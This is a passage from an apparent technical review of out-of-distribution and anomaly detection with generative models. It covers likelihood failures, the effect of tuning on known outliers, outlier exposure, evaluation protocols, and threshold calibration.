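The complexity score's failure on random noise may be partly due to mixed units. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to autoencoder likelihoods differing less between datasets, so that file size dominates the score. But they report an average of 5.98 bits per dimension for the noise, and no model can average fewer than 8 on uniform noise with 256 possible values. The figure is probably in nats, which would make it 8.6 bits. If they subtracted file sizes in bits from likelihoods in nats, the likelihood gap between noise and CIFAR-10 would count as 1.9 bits per dimension instead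 of 2.7, making noise look more normal than it should.

### Combining several models or statistics

Ensemble scores assume that the likelihoods from separately trained models vary more for outliers than for inliers. The best-known one, WAIC, subtracts the variance of the models' log-likelihoods from their average. Serrà and colleagues quote an AUROC of 1.000 from the original paper for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Ren and colleagues measured 0.146 on the same pair with five PixelCNN++ models, and 0.221 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. The typicality study could not reproduce the original results either. If all the models learn the same local structure, they will all give SVHN's house numbers high likelihoods, and the variance penalty will be small.

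Density-of-states estimation, which Morningstar and colleagues proposed in 2021, extends the two-sided test to several statistics. It measures the statistics on inliers, fits a simple density to them, and flags an input with an unusual combination of values. Kim and Yoon place it among the methods that add other information because the likelihood alone often fails. An outlier goes undetected only if it matches the inliers on every statistic, which is harder than matching them on one. But such outliers can still exist, because Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath's theorem applies to any score that gives different inputs the same value.

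### Likelihood on the features of a pretrained network

One can also leave the likelihood uncorrected and compute it on image features instead of pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) pass each image through a pretrained encoder and train a diffusion model on the resulting features, typically 768 to 2,560 numbers per image. They argue that likelihood is a sound score and that the problem is computing it on pixels. The method assumes that the encoder places images with new content away from the inliers.

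Their inliers were the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives AUROCs for the diffusion model with three encoders that learned without labels.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.582 | 0.891 | 0.414 | 0.664 |
| DINO | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.857 | 0.966 | 0.867 | 0.798 |
| DINOv2 | LVD-142M, a much larger collection | 0.941 | 0.933 | 0.993 | 0.860 |

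The encoder affects the results far more than the density model does. Averaged over the four outlier sets, the diffusion model scored 0.638 with MAE and 0.932 with DINOv2. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training features scored 0.666 and 0.931, and one that measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the inlier features scored 0.655 and 0.922. With MAE, the diffusion likelihood ranked iNaturalist images as more normal than ImageNet images, so using features instead of pixels does not by itself prevent a reversal.

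Some encoders may have been pretrained on images similar to the outliers. DINOv2's broad pretraining data probably includes plants like those in iNaturalist. This can't explain the whole improvement, because DINO reached 0.867 on iNaturalist with the same pretraining data as MAE. DINOv2 differs from DINO in both data and training method, so comparing the two can't separate their effects.

The concern is clearer for the supervised encoders, which may have learned the outlier classes from labelled examples. Ding and colleagues list ImageNet-21K as the pretraining data for all six, and the ImageNet-O outliers are ImageNet images from outside the 1,000 inlier classes. In a medical test, the inliers were tissue images without tumours and the outliers were images with tumours. One encoder had been trained partly on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which collects tumour samples. A hospital could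 legitimately use a detector with such an encoder, but the detector's test score would not show how well it detects a disease absent from the encoder's training data.

A perfect detector would score only about 0.87 on Textures according to the overlap formula, so DINO's score of 0.966 means that it also rejects many images that show ImageNet objects.

Järve and colleagues avoided most of the contamination problem by using classifiers trained only on the inlier dataset. They compared the diffusion likelihood with six existing detectors on the same features or classifier outputs.

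| Inliers | Outliers | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.917 | 0.930 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.762 | 0.802 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.794 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | near | 0.522 | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | far | 0.638 | 0.932 | 0.939 |

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the likelihood scored 0.933, so the well-known reversal disappeared even though the encoder had not seen house numbers. But the nearest-neighbour detector did better in every row of the table, most clearly on ImageNet. Near outliers are the harder test of the assumption, because a classifier may lack the features needed to distinguish them.

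Choosing an encoder thus means guessing what the outliers will be like, much as choosing a second density does. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies how to select and combine encoders when the type of outlier is unknown, and measures each encoder's sensitivity using only inliers.

### Two corrections from 2026

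Kim and Yoon return to likelihoods over pixels and prove a bound that explains why noise lowered the likelihood of house numbers. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average log-likelihood of inliers exceeds that of the noisy outliers by at least

(d/2) · log(exp(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P‖p)

The first term is a lower bound on the entropy of the noisy outliers, and it grows with σ. The outliers aren't known in advance, so a detector can't add noise only to them. Kim and Yoon instead use a pretrained image network to set the amount of noise for each image.

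1. Store the network's features for every training image.
2. Find the highest cosine similarity λ between the test image's features and the stored ones.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to the test image, where α is an adjustable setting.
4. Score the noisy image by its likelihood under the flow.

They report that this gave the correct ordering on ten dataset pairs, including some where the plain likelihood already worked. They then gave the flow only the noise, without the image, and still used λ to set the noise's strength. The results were about as good.

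Kim and Yoon take this as evidence that entropy, not content, determines the flow's likelihood. It also implies that the flow contributes very little to detection. When the flow receives only noise, all its information about the test image comes from λ, so the method is in effect a nearest-neighbour detector on pretrained features. The most relevant comparison is therefore with λ used directly as a score.

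The method assumes that outliers have less familiar features than inliers. An unfamiliar breed of dog whose features closely match those of a training image would receive little noise, so the flow's usual bias toward simple images would determine its score. Dataset pairs on which the plain likelihood fails do not test this assumption, because the two datasets' features may be easy to tell apart. The network may also have been trained on images like the outliers. A network pretrained on ImageNet has learned from labelled examples of animals and vehicles, which gives it an advantage when the inliers come from SVHN and the outliers from CIFAR-10.

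The latent-space test of Bomatter and colleagues, described earlier, works on single images and needs no pretrained encoder. An older test for flows checked only an image's distance from the centre of the latent Gaussian. In the typicality study, it flagged just 35% of SVHN batches with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, even with 25 images per batch.

The test assumes that outliers disturb the distribution of the flow's numbers or the correlations between them, and faces partly violate this assumption. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, the test did much worse on CelebA than on SVHN. Its AUROCs on both were almost the same as those of the much simpler linear white noise test.

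## How much do results depend on tuning with known outliers?

Most corrected scores require choosing a setting, such as the noise level for a background model or the compressor for a complexity score. If designers choose these settings by checking what works on the test set, a detector's AUROC can depend heavily on known outliers even when the detector was trained only on inliers.

Knowledge of the outliers most often influences a detector through its hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as the number of layers in a network or the length of an autoencoder's code. It can also influence the choice of score, as when someone who has seen the outliers decides to flag high likelihoods instead of low ones. Designers can also use this knowledge openly by training the model on example outliers.

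Li and colleagues measured how much knowing the outliers can improve detection. They computed the principal components of a classifier's features for inliers and outliers together, then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four ImageNet classifiers. The gain did not carry over to other outliers. With one vision transformer, the components that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

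The usual safeguard is to tune on outliers from a different dataset than the test outliers. Ren and colleagues did this for their background model. They tuned on letters before testing on MNIST digits, and on grey versions of CIFAR-10 images before testing on SVHN. For bacterial genomes, they tuned on classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested on classes discovered later. Tuning a second setting, a penalty on large weights, raised the AUROC on MNIST from 0.973 to 0.994 but made no real difference on SVHN (0.931 and 0.930).

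Using separate outlier datasets for tuning and testing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Letters and digits, for example, are both isolated characters on a plain background, so a setting that suits one will probably suit the other. Future outliers may look like neither, so the same setting may not work for them.

### Six detectors and four ways to choose settings

Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2018), in *Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?*, tested how much the ranking of detectors depends on tuning. They compared six methods on 35 non-image datasets, mostly small tables of measurements. The two classical methods were a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores a sample by its average distance to the k closest training samples, and an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags samples that take few splits to isolate. The other four were an ordinary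 autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a feature-matching GAN, whose generator must also reproduce the critic's internal features. The autoencoders used reconstruction error as their score and the GANs combined it with the critic's output, so none of the four used a likelihood.

The models trained on 80% of each dataset's inliers. The test set held the remaining inliers, plus enough outliers to make up 5% of it. The researchers repeated the sampling ten times and chose each method's settings in four ways:

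1. Take the settings with the highest AUROC on the test set itself.
2. Add a small sample of known outliers to the training set, score everything, and take the settings with the highest AUROC there.
3. Look only at the 5% of that set with the highest outlier scores, and take the settings for which the largest share are true outliers.
4. Do the same with the top 1%.

The last two simulate an analyst who has no labels and can inspect only the most suspicious samples. The table gives each method's average rank over the 35 datasets, where 1 is best and 6 is worst.

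| Settings chosen by | Nearest neighbours | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | GAN | Feature-matching GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test AUROC | 3.94 | 5.63 | 3.47 | 2.07 | 3.90 | 1.99 |
| Training AUROC | 3.13 | 4.61 | 3.63 | 2.84 | 4.46 | 2.33 |
| Precision in top 5% | 2.57 | 4.07 | 3.24 | 2.73 | 4.90 | 3.49 |
| Precision in top 1% | 2.14 | 3.53 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 4.97 | 4.30 |

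With six methods and 35 datasets, two average ranks must differ by more than 1.2745 to be significantly different at the 5% level. When settings were chosen using the test set, which Škvára and colleagues call "obviously cheating", the variational autoencoder's average rank was 1.87 better than that of nearest neighbours and the feature-matching GAN's was 1.95 better, so both differences were significant. Under the other three rules for choosing settings, no generative model was significantly better than nearest neighbours.

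With the top 1% rule, nearest neighbours led the feature-matching GAN by 2.16 and the ordinary GAN by 2.83. Both leads were significant, but its 0.79 lead over the variational autoencoder was not.

Nearest neighbours rose in the ranking because the other methods' scores fell. Its average AUROC was 0.90 under the first rule and 0.88 under the second and third, while the feature-matching GAN's fell from 0.95 to 0.91 and then to 0.80. On a dataset of diabetes records from Pima women, the GAN scored 0.98 with the first rule and 0.70 with the third, while nearest neighbours scored 0.91 and 0.89.

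Part of the GAN's advantage under the first rule may be luck. The GAN had up to 450 combinations of settings, against at most five for nearest neighbours, and the one that scored best on the test set was chosen separately for each of the ten samples. Some test sets were also tiny. Sonar's would have 22 inliers, a fifth of the dataset's 110, and about one outlier, since outliers made up 5% of the test set. A random ranking has a 1 in 23 chance of putting a single outlier above 22 inliers. Among 450 independent random rankings, at least one would almost certainly be perfect, but among five the chance is only about 20%.

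Real settings are neither random nor independent, so this exaggerates the effect. The feature-matching GAN did have some real ability on Sonar, since it still scored 0.93 under the top 1% rule, compared with 0.81 for nearest neighbours. But its perfect 1.00 under the first rule probably overstates that ability.

### What changes with more outliers or none

*Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (Škvára, Franců and colleagues, 2020), a later and much larger study by most of the same group, tested 26 methods on 40 tabular and 6 image datasets, training more than 1.3 million models. It tried up to 100 random configurations of each method on each dataset, which removes some of the unfairness of comparing 450 tries with five.

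The researchers varied how many known outliers were available for validation. At one extreme, half of all known outliers went into the validation set and the other half into the test set. At the other, the validation set was clean, meaning it held only inliers. In that case, classical methods ran with default settings, and for deep models the researchers picked the version that gave new inliers the lowest outlier scores.

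They also distinguished statistical outliers, which lie where inliers are rare, from semantic outliers, which differ only in the aspect the user cares about. If the inliers are photographs of birds, mostly against the sky, a bird on grass is a statistical outlier and an airplane in the sky is a semantic one. The researchers considered the outliers statistical in most of the image datasets, but semantic in CIFAR-10 and SVHN when one class served as the inliers.

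| Data | Half of known outliers used for validation | Clean validation |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | One-class support vector machine (SVM) first | Nearest neighbours first |
| Images, statistical outliers | Wasserstein and variational autoencoders first | Autoencoders and nearest neighbours near the top |
| Images, semantic outliers | Feature-matching GAN first by a wide margin | Feature-matching GAN last |

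On semantic outliers, nearest neighbours and the one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around the inliers, did very badly when there were many validation outliers but were among the best methods when there were none. A paper could report that the feature-matching GAN is the best or the worst method on the same images, depending on how the GAN was tuned.

Škvára and colleagues suggest that tuning with many known outliers becomes supervised classification, with the settings acting as trained parameters. Even with such tuning, the feature-matching GAN's AUROC was only 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.74 on SVHN.

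Many methods, most clearly the one-class SVM, did worse when tuned on a validation set with a handful of known outliers than on one with none. This is presumably because the search found settings that happened to catch those few examples. Nearest neighbours, the Wasserstein autoencoder and the RealNVP flow lost accuracy only slowly as the number of known outliers fell, which the researchers attribute to these methods' more exact estimates of likelihood.

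The clean results depend on choosing the model with the lowest scores on new inliers. This makes sense for a proper likelihood, where it means choosing the best fit, but much less sense for a GAN, whose score has no such meaning. The selection rule may therefore be partly responsible for the GAN's last place. Default settings also draw on outside knowledge. The researchers suspect that published defaults depend heavily on the datasets used in the papers that recommend them.

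According to *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025), existing methods for choosing settings without known outliers provide limited benefit. The paper suggests grouping datasets by properties such as the type of anomaly, so that success on one dataset is evidence about others in its group.

Newer results on machine sounds are more encouraging. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) compared ways to choose among nearest-neighbour systems. Choosing with labelled anomalies from related machines beat random choice by 3.58 percentage points, while using only the variance of the inliers' scores beat it by 2.40 points. On the evaluation data, the best methods that used artificial anomalies outperformed selection with labelled ones. These results may not extend to generative models, which have more settings to get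 wrong than nearest-neighbour systems.

### Choosing on one outlier dataset and testing on others

In the larger Škvára study, the validation and test outliers still came from the same source. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, propose a scheme with three datasets, which they call OD-test:

1. Train the detector on the inlier dataset.
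2. Choose its threshold and remaining settings so that it best separates other inliers from a second dataset, the validation outliers.
3. Measure its accuracy on new inliers and a third dataset, the test outliers, counting both groups equally.
4. Repeat with every suitable combination of datasets and average the results.

The researchers ran each method on 308 combinations of three datasets and compared the results with 46 ordinary two-dataset tests. The clearest case was a plain classifier trained to tell the inliers from the validation outliers. It was nearly perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy dropped to 68% on a third dataset, compared with 50% for guessing.

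This classifier is an extreme example because it learned about outliers from only one dataset. Other detectors lost accuracy too, and in general the methods that could adapt most to the validation outliers had the most inflated two-dataset scores. Even the best method, ODIN, which uses a classifier's confidence after small changes to the image, averaged below 80%.

PixelCNN++ did surprisingly badly, sometimes worse than guessing. Shafaei and colleagues suspect that its likelihoods are unreliable far from the training data. Outliers getting higher likelihoods than inliers, as described earlier, would also produce this result. If a low-likelihood threshold wrongly flags 5% of inliers and the test outliers all have high likelihoods, the detector accepts every outlier and its accuracy is (95% + 0%) / 2 = 47.5%.

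Knowledge of outliers can influence how a detector scores data. For autoencoders, for example, the researchers flagged reconstruction errors that were far from a central value in either direction, because outliers could have unusually low errors as well as high ones. This improved accuracy, but thinking of it requires having looked at some outliers.

The scheme tests whether a choice made on one kind of outlier works on another, but it doesn't measure how well the detector would do on outliers unlike any of the datasets in the collection. Because it measures accuracy at a fixed threshold, a lower score may mean that the threshold failed to transfer even though the detector still ranked the outliers well.

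### Training on example outliers

Outlier exposure gives the model example outliers during training. Salehi and colleagues write its objective in a general form:

average over inliers of L(x) + λ · average over example outliers of L_OE(x′)

L is the model's ordinary training loss, L_OE penalizes the model for treating the known outliers as inliers, and λ sets the balance between the two. For a classifier, L_OE usually pushes the predictions on the known outliers towards equal probabilities for all classes. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which introduced the method, also applied it to a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, where it improved the model's density estimates on outliers.

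*PANDA* (2020), a method that adapts pretrained features, uses a simpler version in which a classifier learns to separate the inliers from the examples. The mathematics of this version explains when exposure should work. If the two groups are equally large, the best possible output is

σ(x) = p_example(x) / [p_example(x) + p_in(x)]

The classifier's score ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio p_example/p_in, so the classifier is the optimal detector if the test outliers follow the same distribution as the examples. Otherwise, the examples are another stand-in for the unknown outlier density. *PANDA* explicitly assumes that the examples resemble the anomalies more than they resemble the normal data.

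Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra class for outliers that contained cups and skyscrapers. The network recognized bottles and cans as outliers because they resemble cups, but it could not reliably recognize hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In a second experiment, they exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to a broad set of natural images. Detection improved on most benchmarks with new classes, but not on MNIST. Exposure also reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images that showed familiar classes under changed conditions.

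Holding out some classes of the outlier dataset does not solve the problem. In *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025) exposed a vision transformer to some classes of an outlier dataset and tested it on the others. The table gives the share of outliers that a nearest-neighbour detector using the transformer's features caught at a 5% false alarm rate.

| Inliers | Outliers | Without exposure | With exposure |
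|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST | 23% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten letters | 26% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 35% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 18% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 73% | 71% |
| Some CIFAR-100 classes | Other CIFAR-100 classes | 34% | 36% |

Exposure to known outliers helped enormously when the outliers came from a visibly different source, but hardly at all when both groups came from the CIFAR datasets, which share a source. The network most likely learned to recognize the outlier dataset by its style or processing. This would help it detect the dataset's other classes, but not new objects photographed and processed like the inliers. The TinyImageNet result fits this explanation. A detector that catches 99.6% of the images is also rejecting familiar objects, unless someone removed the classes that TinyImageNet shares with CIFAR-100.

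### Dual cross-validation

The figures above come from a study of how to evaluate detectors with reasonable effort. Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into k parts, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining part, and repeats until each part has been the test set. Applying this carelessly to outlier exposure would put images of the same outlier class in both the training and test sets.

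Urrea-Castaño and colleagues therefore include every inlier class in each part, in its usual proportion, but put each outlier class entirely into one part. An exposed detector is then always tested on outlier classes it has not seen.

Datasets with nested classes need more care. If dogs are the inliers and all the outliers are birds, the test is easy, so the researchers also hold out some classes within each broader group. But if the inliers should include all dogs, every breed must appear in training, or the detector may flag a Shih Tzu only because the training data had none.

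To check the scheme, the researchers first compared eight detectors over 100 random splits and noted which pairs differed significantly. They then ran dual cross-validation ten times. A difference found over the 100 splits reappeared in an average of 8.0 to 9.9 of the ten runs, depending on the performance measure and significance level. Differences not found over the 100 splits appeared in an average of 0.5 to 2.1 runs.

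Dual cross-validation can show whether a ranking depends on a lucky split, with much less computation than 100 repetitions. But both procedures draw on the same datasets, so agreement between them doesn't show whether the ranking holds for outliers from a new source. Pairing dual cross-validation with the three-dataset scheme would test both whether the ranking depends on the split and whether it holds for new outliers.

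### Searching for the outliers that fool a detector

In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) look for a detector's worst failures instead of averaging its performance over a fixed test set. Their method needs only the score the detector gives each image.

1. Train an image generator g on the outlier dataset. It turns a list of 64 numbers, z, into a new image g(z), such as a house number that nobody photographed.
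2. Start from a random z and repeatedly propose a small change. Always accept a change that lowers the outlier score f(g(z)), and sometimes accept one that raises it, so that the search can leave a dead end.
3. After 2,000 steps, keep the image with the lowest outlier score.
4. Repeat the search 5,000 times and compute the AUROC of the kept images against ordinary inliers.

A simpler version changes only the colours of a real outlier, or only its position, size and angle. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as inliers.

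| Detector | SVHN test images | SVHN, worst colours | SVHN, worst generated | CelebA, worst generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.992 | 0.893 | 0.484 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.953 | 0.620 | 0.736 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.484 | 0.169 | 0.046 |
| Normalized autoencoder | 0.935 | 0.704 | 0.005 | 0.098 |
| Glow | 0.069 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.036 |

CSI learns its features by comparing altered copies of images, including recoloured ones, which probably explains its resistance to new colours. The normalized autoencoder is an energy-based model. The first three detectors are practically tied on the SVHN test images, but their scores differ widely under the search. Some of the Mahalanobis detector's settings were tuned on images from the same outlier dataset, and it lost its near-perfect score when the colours changed. Tuning may not be the cause, since detectors without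 it also failed badly.

These numbers describe the worst case. If a detector wrongly accepted only one generated image in 1,000, 2,000 independent draws would still include at least one such image 86% of the time. So a detector can have an AUROC near zero after the search and still perform well on ordinary house numbers. The search can prove that a weakness exists and show what it looks like. Yoon and colleagues found, for instance, that the Mahalanobis detector confidently accepts pink and cyan images. But the search cannot show how often such images will turn up, and it explores only variations on one outlier dataset. Results can differ on another dataset, as with CSI, which looked fairly robust on house numbers but did no better than chance on faces.

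### Why nearest neighbours belongs in every comparison

A nearest-neighbour detector has essentially one setting, k, so there is little for an evaluator to tune. It is also a density estimate in its own right. If r is the distance from x to its k-th nearest of N training samples in d dimensions, then

p(x) ≈ k / (N · V · rᵈ)

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Ranking inputs by r is thus a likelihood test with a very crude density. A generative model that cannot beat it has not shown that its more elaborate density helps with detection. In the 2018 experiments, nearest neighbours took 0.15 seconds to fit on average and the variational autoencoder about 18 minutes.

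Škvára and colleagues complain that most papers on deep detectors leave out the nearest-neighbour baseline. Many compare with the Local Outlier Factor, another classical method, although earlier studies had found that it does not consistently beat nearest neighbours.

Shafaei and colleagues found that distances between raw pixels worked as well as or better than other methods on small grey images but came close to guessing on larger photographs. For photographs, the nearest-neighbour baseline should use features from a pretrained network. The generative model should get the same features, because otherwise a difference in score may come from the encoder. With DINOv2 features, for example, the diffusion model of Ding and colleagues did almost exactly as well as nearest neighbours. Nearest neighbours is not always the strongest simple method, however. Without exposure, the Mahalanobis distance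 caught more outliers on nine of the eleven dataset pairs that Urrea-Castaño and colleagues tested.

A baseline also needs the same tuning as the methods it is compared with. In the larger Škvára study, the one-class SVM ranked first on tabular data, although many earlier comparisons had ranked it much lower. Škvára and colleagues traced the difference to the kernel, the function the method uses to measure similarity, which most researchers fix in advance. When the team fixed it too and used a commonly recommended value for the method's other main setting, the SVM's average rank fell from 2.9 to 8.1, well behind both variational autoencoders and nearest neighbours.

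## Does a high benchmark score give a usable alarm?

Anyone who uses a detector has to pick a threshold, and AUROC doesn't help them choose one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so transformations that preserve the order don't change it. An AUROC of 1 means that some threshold perfectly separates the test inliers from the test outliers, but the user can't learn from it where that threshold lies, how wide the gap around it is, or whether it would work on other outliers.

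Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that researchers often evaluate a detector as if it had a separate threshold for each outlier dataset, while a deployed detector has only one. Their example is ODIN, which uses a classifier's confidence. With CIFAR-10 as inliers, ODIN had an AUROC of 0.991 on TinyImageNet and 0.899 on SVHN.

| How the threshold was chosen | CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged | TinyImageNet images missed | SVHN images missed |
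|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 4.3% | 50.9% |
| Balance the two errors on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 17.0% |
| Balance the two errors on SVHN itself | 18.5% | – | 18.5% |

Despite its AUROC of 0.90, this detector misses half of the house numbers at a 5% false alarm rate. The result in the last row also requires knowing the outliers in advance. The version of FPR95 that counts outliers as positives has the same flaw, since the evaluator sets its threshold using the test outliers.

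Very low AUROCs are also hard to turn into a usable alarm. The Gaussian that scored 0.02 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN separates the two datasets almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Anyone deploying a detector has to choose the direction before any outliers arrive, and reversing a score to suit one set of outliers can ruin it for another. For the flow-matching model of Bomatter and colleagues, a reversal would raise the AUROC on SVHN from 0.105 to 0.895 but lower it from 1.00 to 0.00 on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise.

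A detector can also rank inputs in the right direction and still give a poor alarm. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested detectors on a trained agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They introduced a fault a third of the way through each run and counted how many of the remaining 334 steps passed before a detector raised an alarm, recording 334 if it never did. The detector with the best average AUROC (0.874), which predicts the next state from the current state and action, had an average delay of 271.9 steps.

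For a fault that exaggerated the spacecraft's movements, this detector had an AUROC of 0.927 and took 297.3 steps to raise an alarm. Another detector, based on simple statistics of recent measurements, had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 26.9 steps. The slower detector's threshold was the highest score it had given to any held-out inlier. Its scores during a fault were usually higher than normal scores from the same moment of the flight, but they rarely exceeded that threshold. A short delay doesn't prove that a detector is good either, because one that raises alarms at random is also quick.

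### Rare outliers make most alarms false

Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are outliers, and a detector catches 95% of them with a 5% false alarm rate. It correctly flags 95 outliers and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 inliers, which is 495. Only 16% of its 590 alarms are real.

This would be an excellent detector by the usual standard. If the scores of inliers and outliers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99. The table shows the same detector at stricter thresholds.

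| False alarm rate | Outliers caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 83 | 99 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 10 | 85% |

The share of alarms that are real is called precision, and the share of outliers caught is called recall. If outliers make up a fraction π of the inputs, R is the recall and F is the false alarm rate, then

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

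A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. Average precision, used earlier, summarizes the curve in one number. Ahmed and Courville don't report AUROC. They argue that it is too optimistic when outliers are rare and detecting them is the main goal, because it doesn't change with the proportion of outliers. Precision is also more useful when somebody has to investigate every alarm.

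However, the curve is valid only for the proportion of outliers in the test. The standard test sets contain 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 SVHN images, so 72% of the inputs are outliers when a study uses all of them. At that proportion, the detector in the example would have a precision of 98% at its 5% threshold, compared with 16% when outliers make up 1% of the inputs. An evaluator who expects a different proportion can recompute precision with the formula, since R and F don't depend on π. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion either, which is an advantage when nobody knows it.

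### A measure of the gap between scores

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), a measure that takes the threshold into account. It requires outlier scores between 0 and 1. One curve shows the share of inliers wrongly flagged at each threshold in that range, and another shows the share of outliers missed. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves. A detector that gives every inlier 0 and every outlier 1 has a perfect AUTC of 0, and one that can't tell them apart has an AUTC of 0.5.

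The two areas have a simple meaning. The area under the false alarm curve equals the average inlier score, and the area under the missed-outlier curve equals 1 minus the average outlier score. Therefore

AUTC = ½ · (1 + average inlier score − average outlier score)

AUTC thus improves as the difference between the averages grows, which should leave more room for choosing a threshold. But it does not measure how much the scores overlap. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared ODIN with SNGP, a classifier whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process. On TinyImageNet, SNGP had the better AUTC (0.264 against 0.336), although ODIN had the better AUROC (0.991 against 0.974). At a 5% false alarm rate, SNGP missed 14.1% of the outliers despite its better AUTC, while ODIN missed 4.3%.

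AUTC has a more basic problem when the scores are likelihoods. As its inventors acknowledge, its value changes when the scores are transformed. A log-likelihood can be any number, so the evaluator has to choose how to map it to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a detector gives all inliers 0.4 and all outliers 0.6, which makes its AUTC 0.4. A steeper transformation could move the scores to 0.01 and 0.99 and lower the AUTC to 0.01 without changing any decision the detector can make.

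Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also recommend choosing a single threshold using inliers or separate validation outliers, then reporting both error rates at that threshold for every test dataset. For generative detectors, this is the more useful of their proposals.

### Setting the threshold with inliers alone

Held-out inliers are enough to control the false alarm rate. To aim for a rate of α, one scores n inliers that the model hasn't trained on, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the score at position

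k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

as the threshold. The detector flags any input with a higher outlier score. With 1,000 held-out inliers and α = 5%, k is 951, so the threshold is the 50th-highest score.

The true rate will vary around 5%, because the threshold depends on which 1,000 inliers were used to set it. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate will usually be between 4.3% and 5.7%. The relative error is much larger for strict thresholds. For α = 0.1%, the threshold is the highest of the 1,000 scores, so it depends on a single inlier. There is then a 5% chance that the true rate is at least three times the intended one.

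*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) also distinguishes a rate that holds on average from one that holds for a particular set of inliers. The true rate varies from one set to another according to a beta distribution, which the paper uses to find a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below α with a chosen probability. With 1,000 inliers, an engineer who wants to be 95% sure that the rate is at most 5% would set the threshold at about the 39th-highest score instead of the 50th.

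The same idea can turn any score into a conformal p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out inliers that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

Flagging inputs with p(x) ≤ α is equivalent to the threshold rule above. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) gives a short proof that this flags an inlier with probability at most α. If x is an inlier, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so the chance that it is among the highest α(n + 1), rounded down, is at most α. Ties can only make false alarms rarer.

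The proof requires the new inlier and the held-out ones to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate. *Another Fit Bites the Dust* (2025) used a normalizing flow's likelihood as the score and found that calibration worked regardless of how accurate the likelihood was.

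The proof is general, but it doesn't cover outliers. It also holds for a detector that assigns random scores, which would have a 5% false alarm rate and a 5% chance of catching any outlier. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 could have a controlled false alarm rate and still accept nearly every image of a house number. Bomatter and colleagues note that nobody can control the rate of missed outliers without making assumptions about the outliers. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which calibrates a detector for a model that predicts the results of actions, also limits its guarantee to data from the training distribution.

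Even for inliers, the guarantee applies only to the average false-alarm rate. A detector could meet a 5% rate by wrongly flagging half of the images in a group that makes up a tenth of the inliers, and none of the others. Calibrating each group separately prevents this if the groups are known and large enough.

Combining detectors can also break the guarantee on the false alarm rate. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) calibrates three detectors to a 5% false alarm rate each and accepts an input only if all three do. The guarantee covers each detector but not the combined filter, whose false alarm rate could be as high as 15%. Combining the scores before calibrating fixes this.

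### False alarm rates in practice

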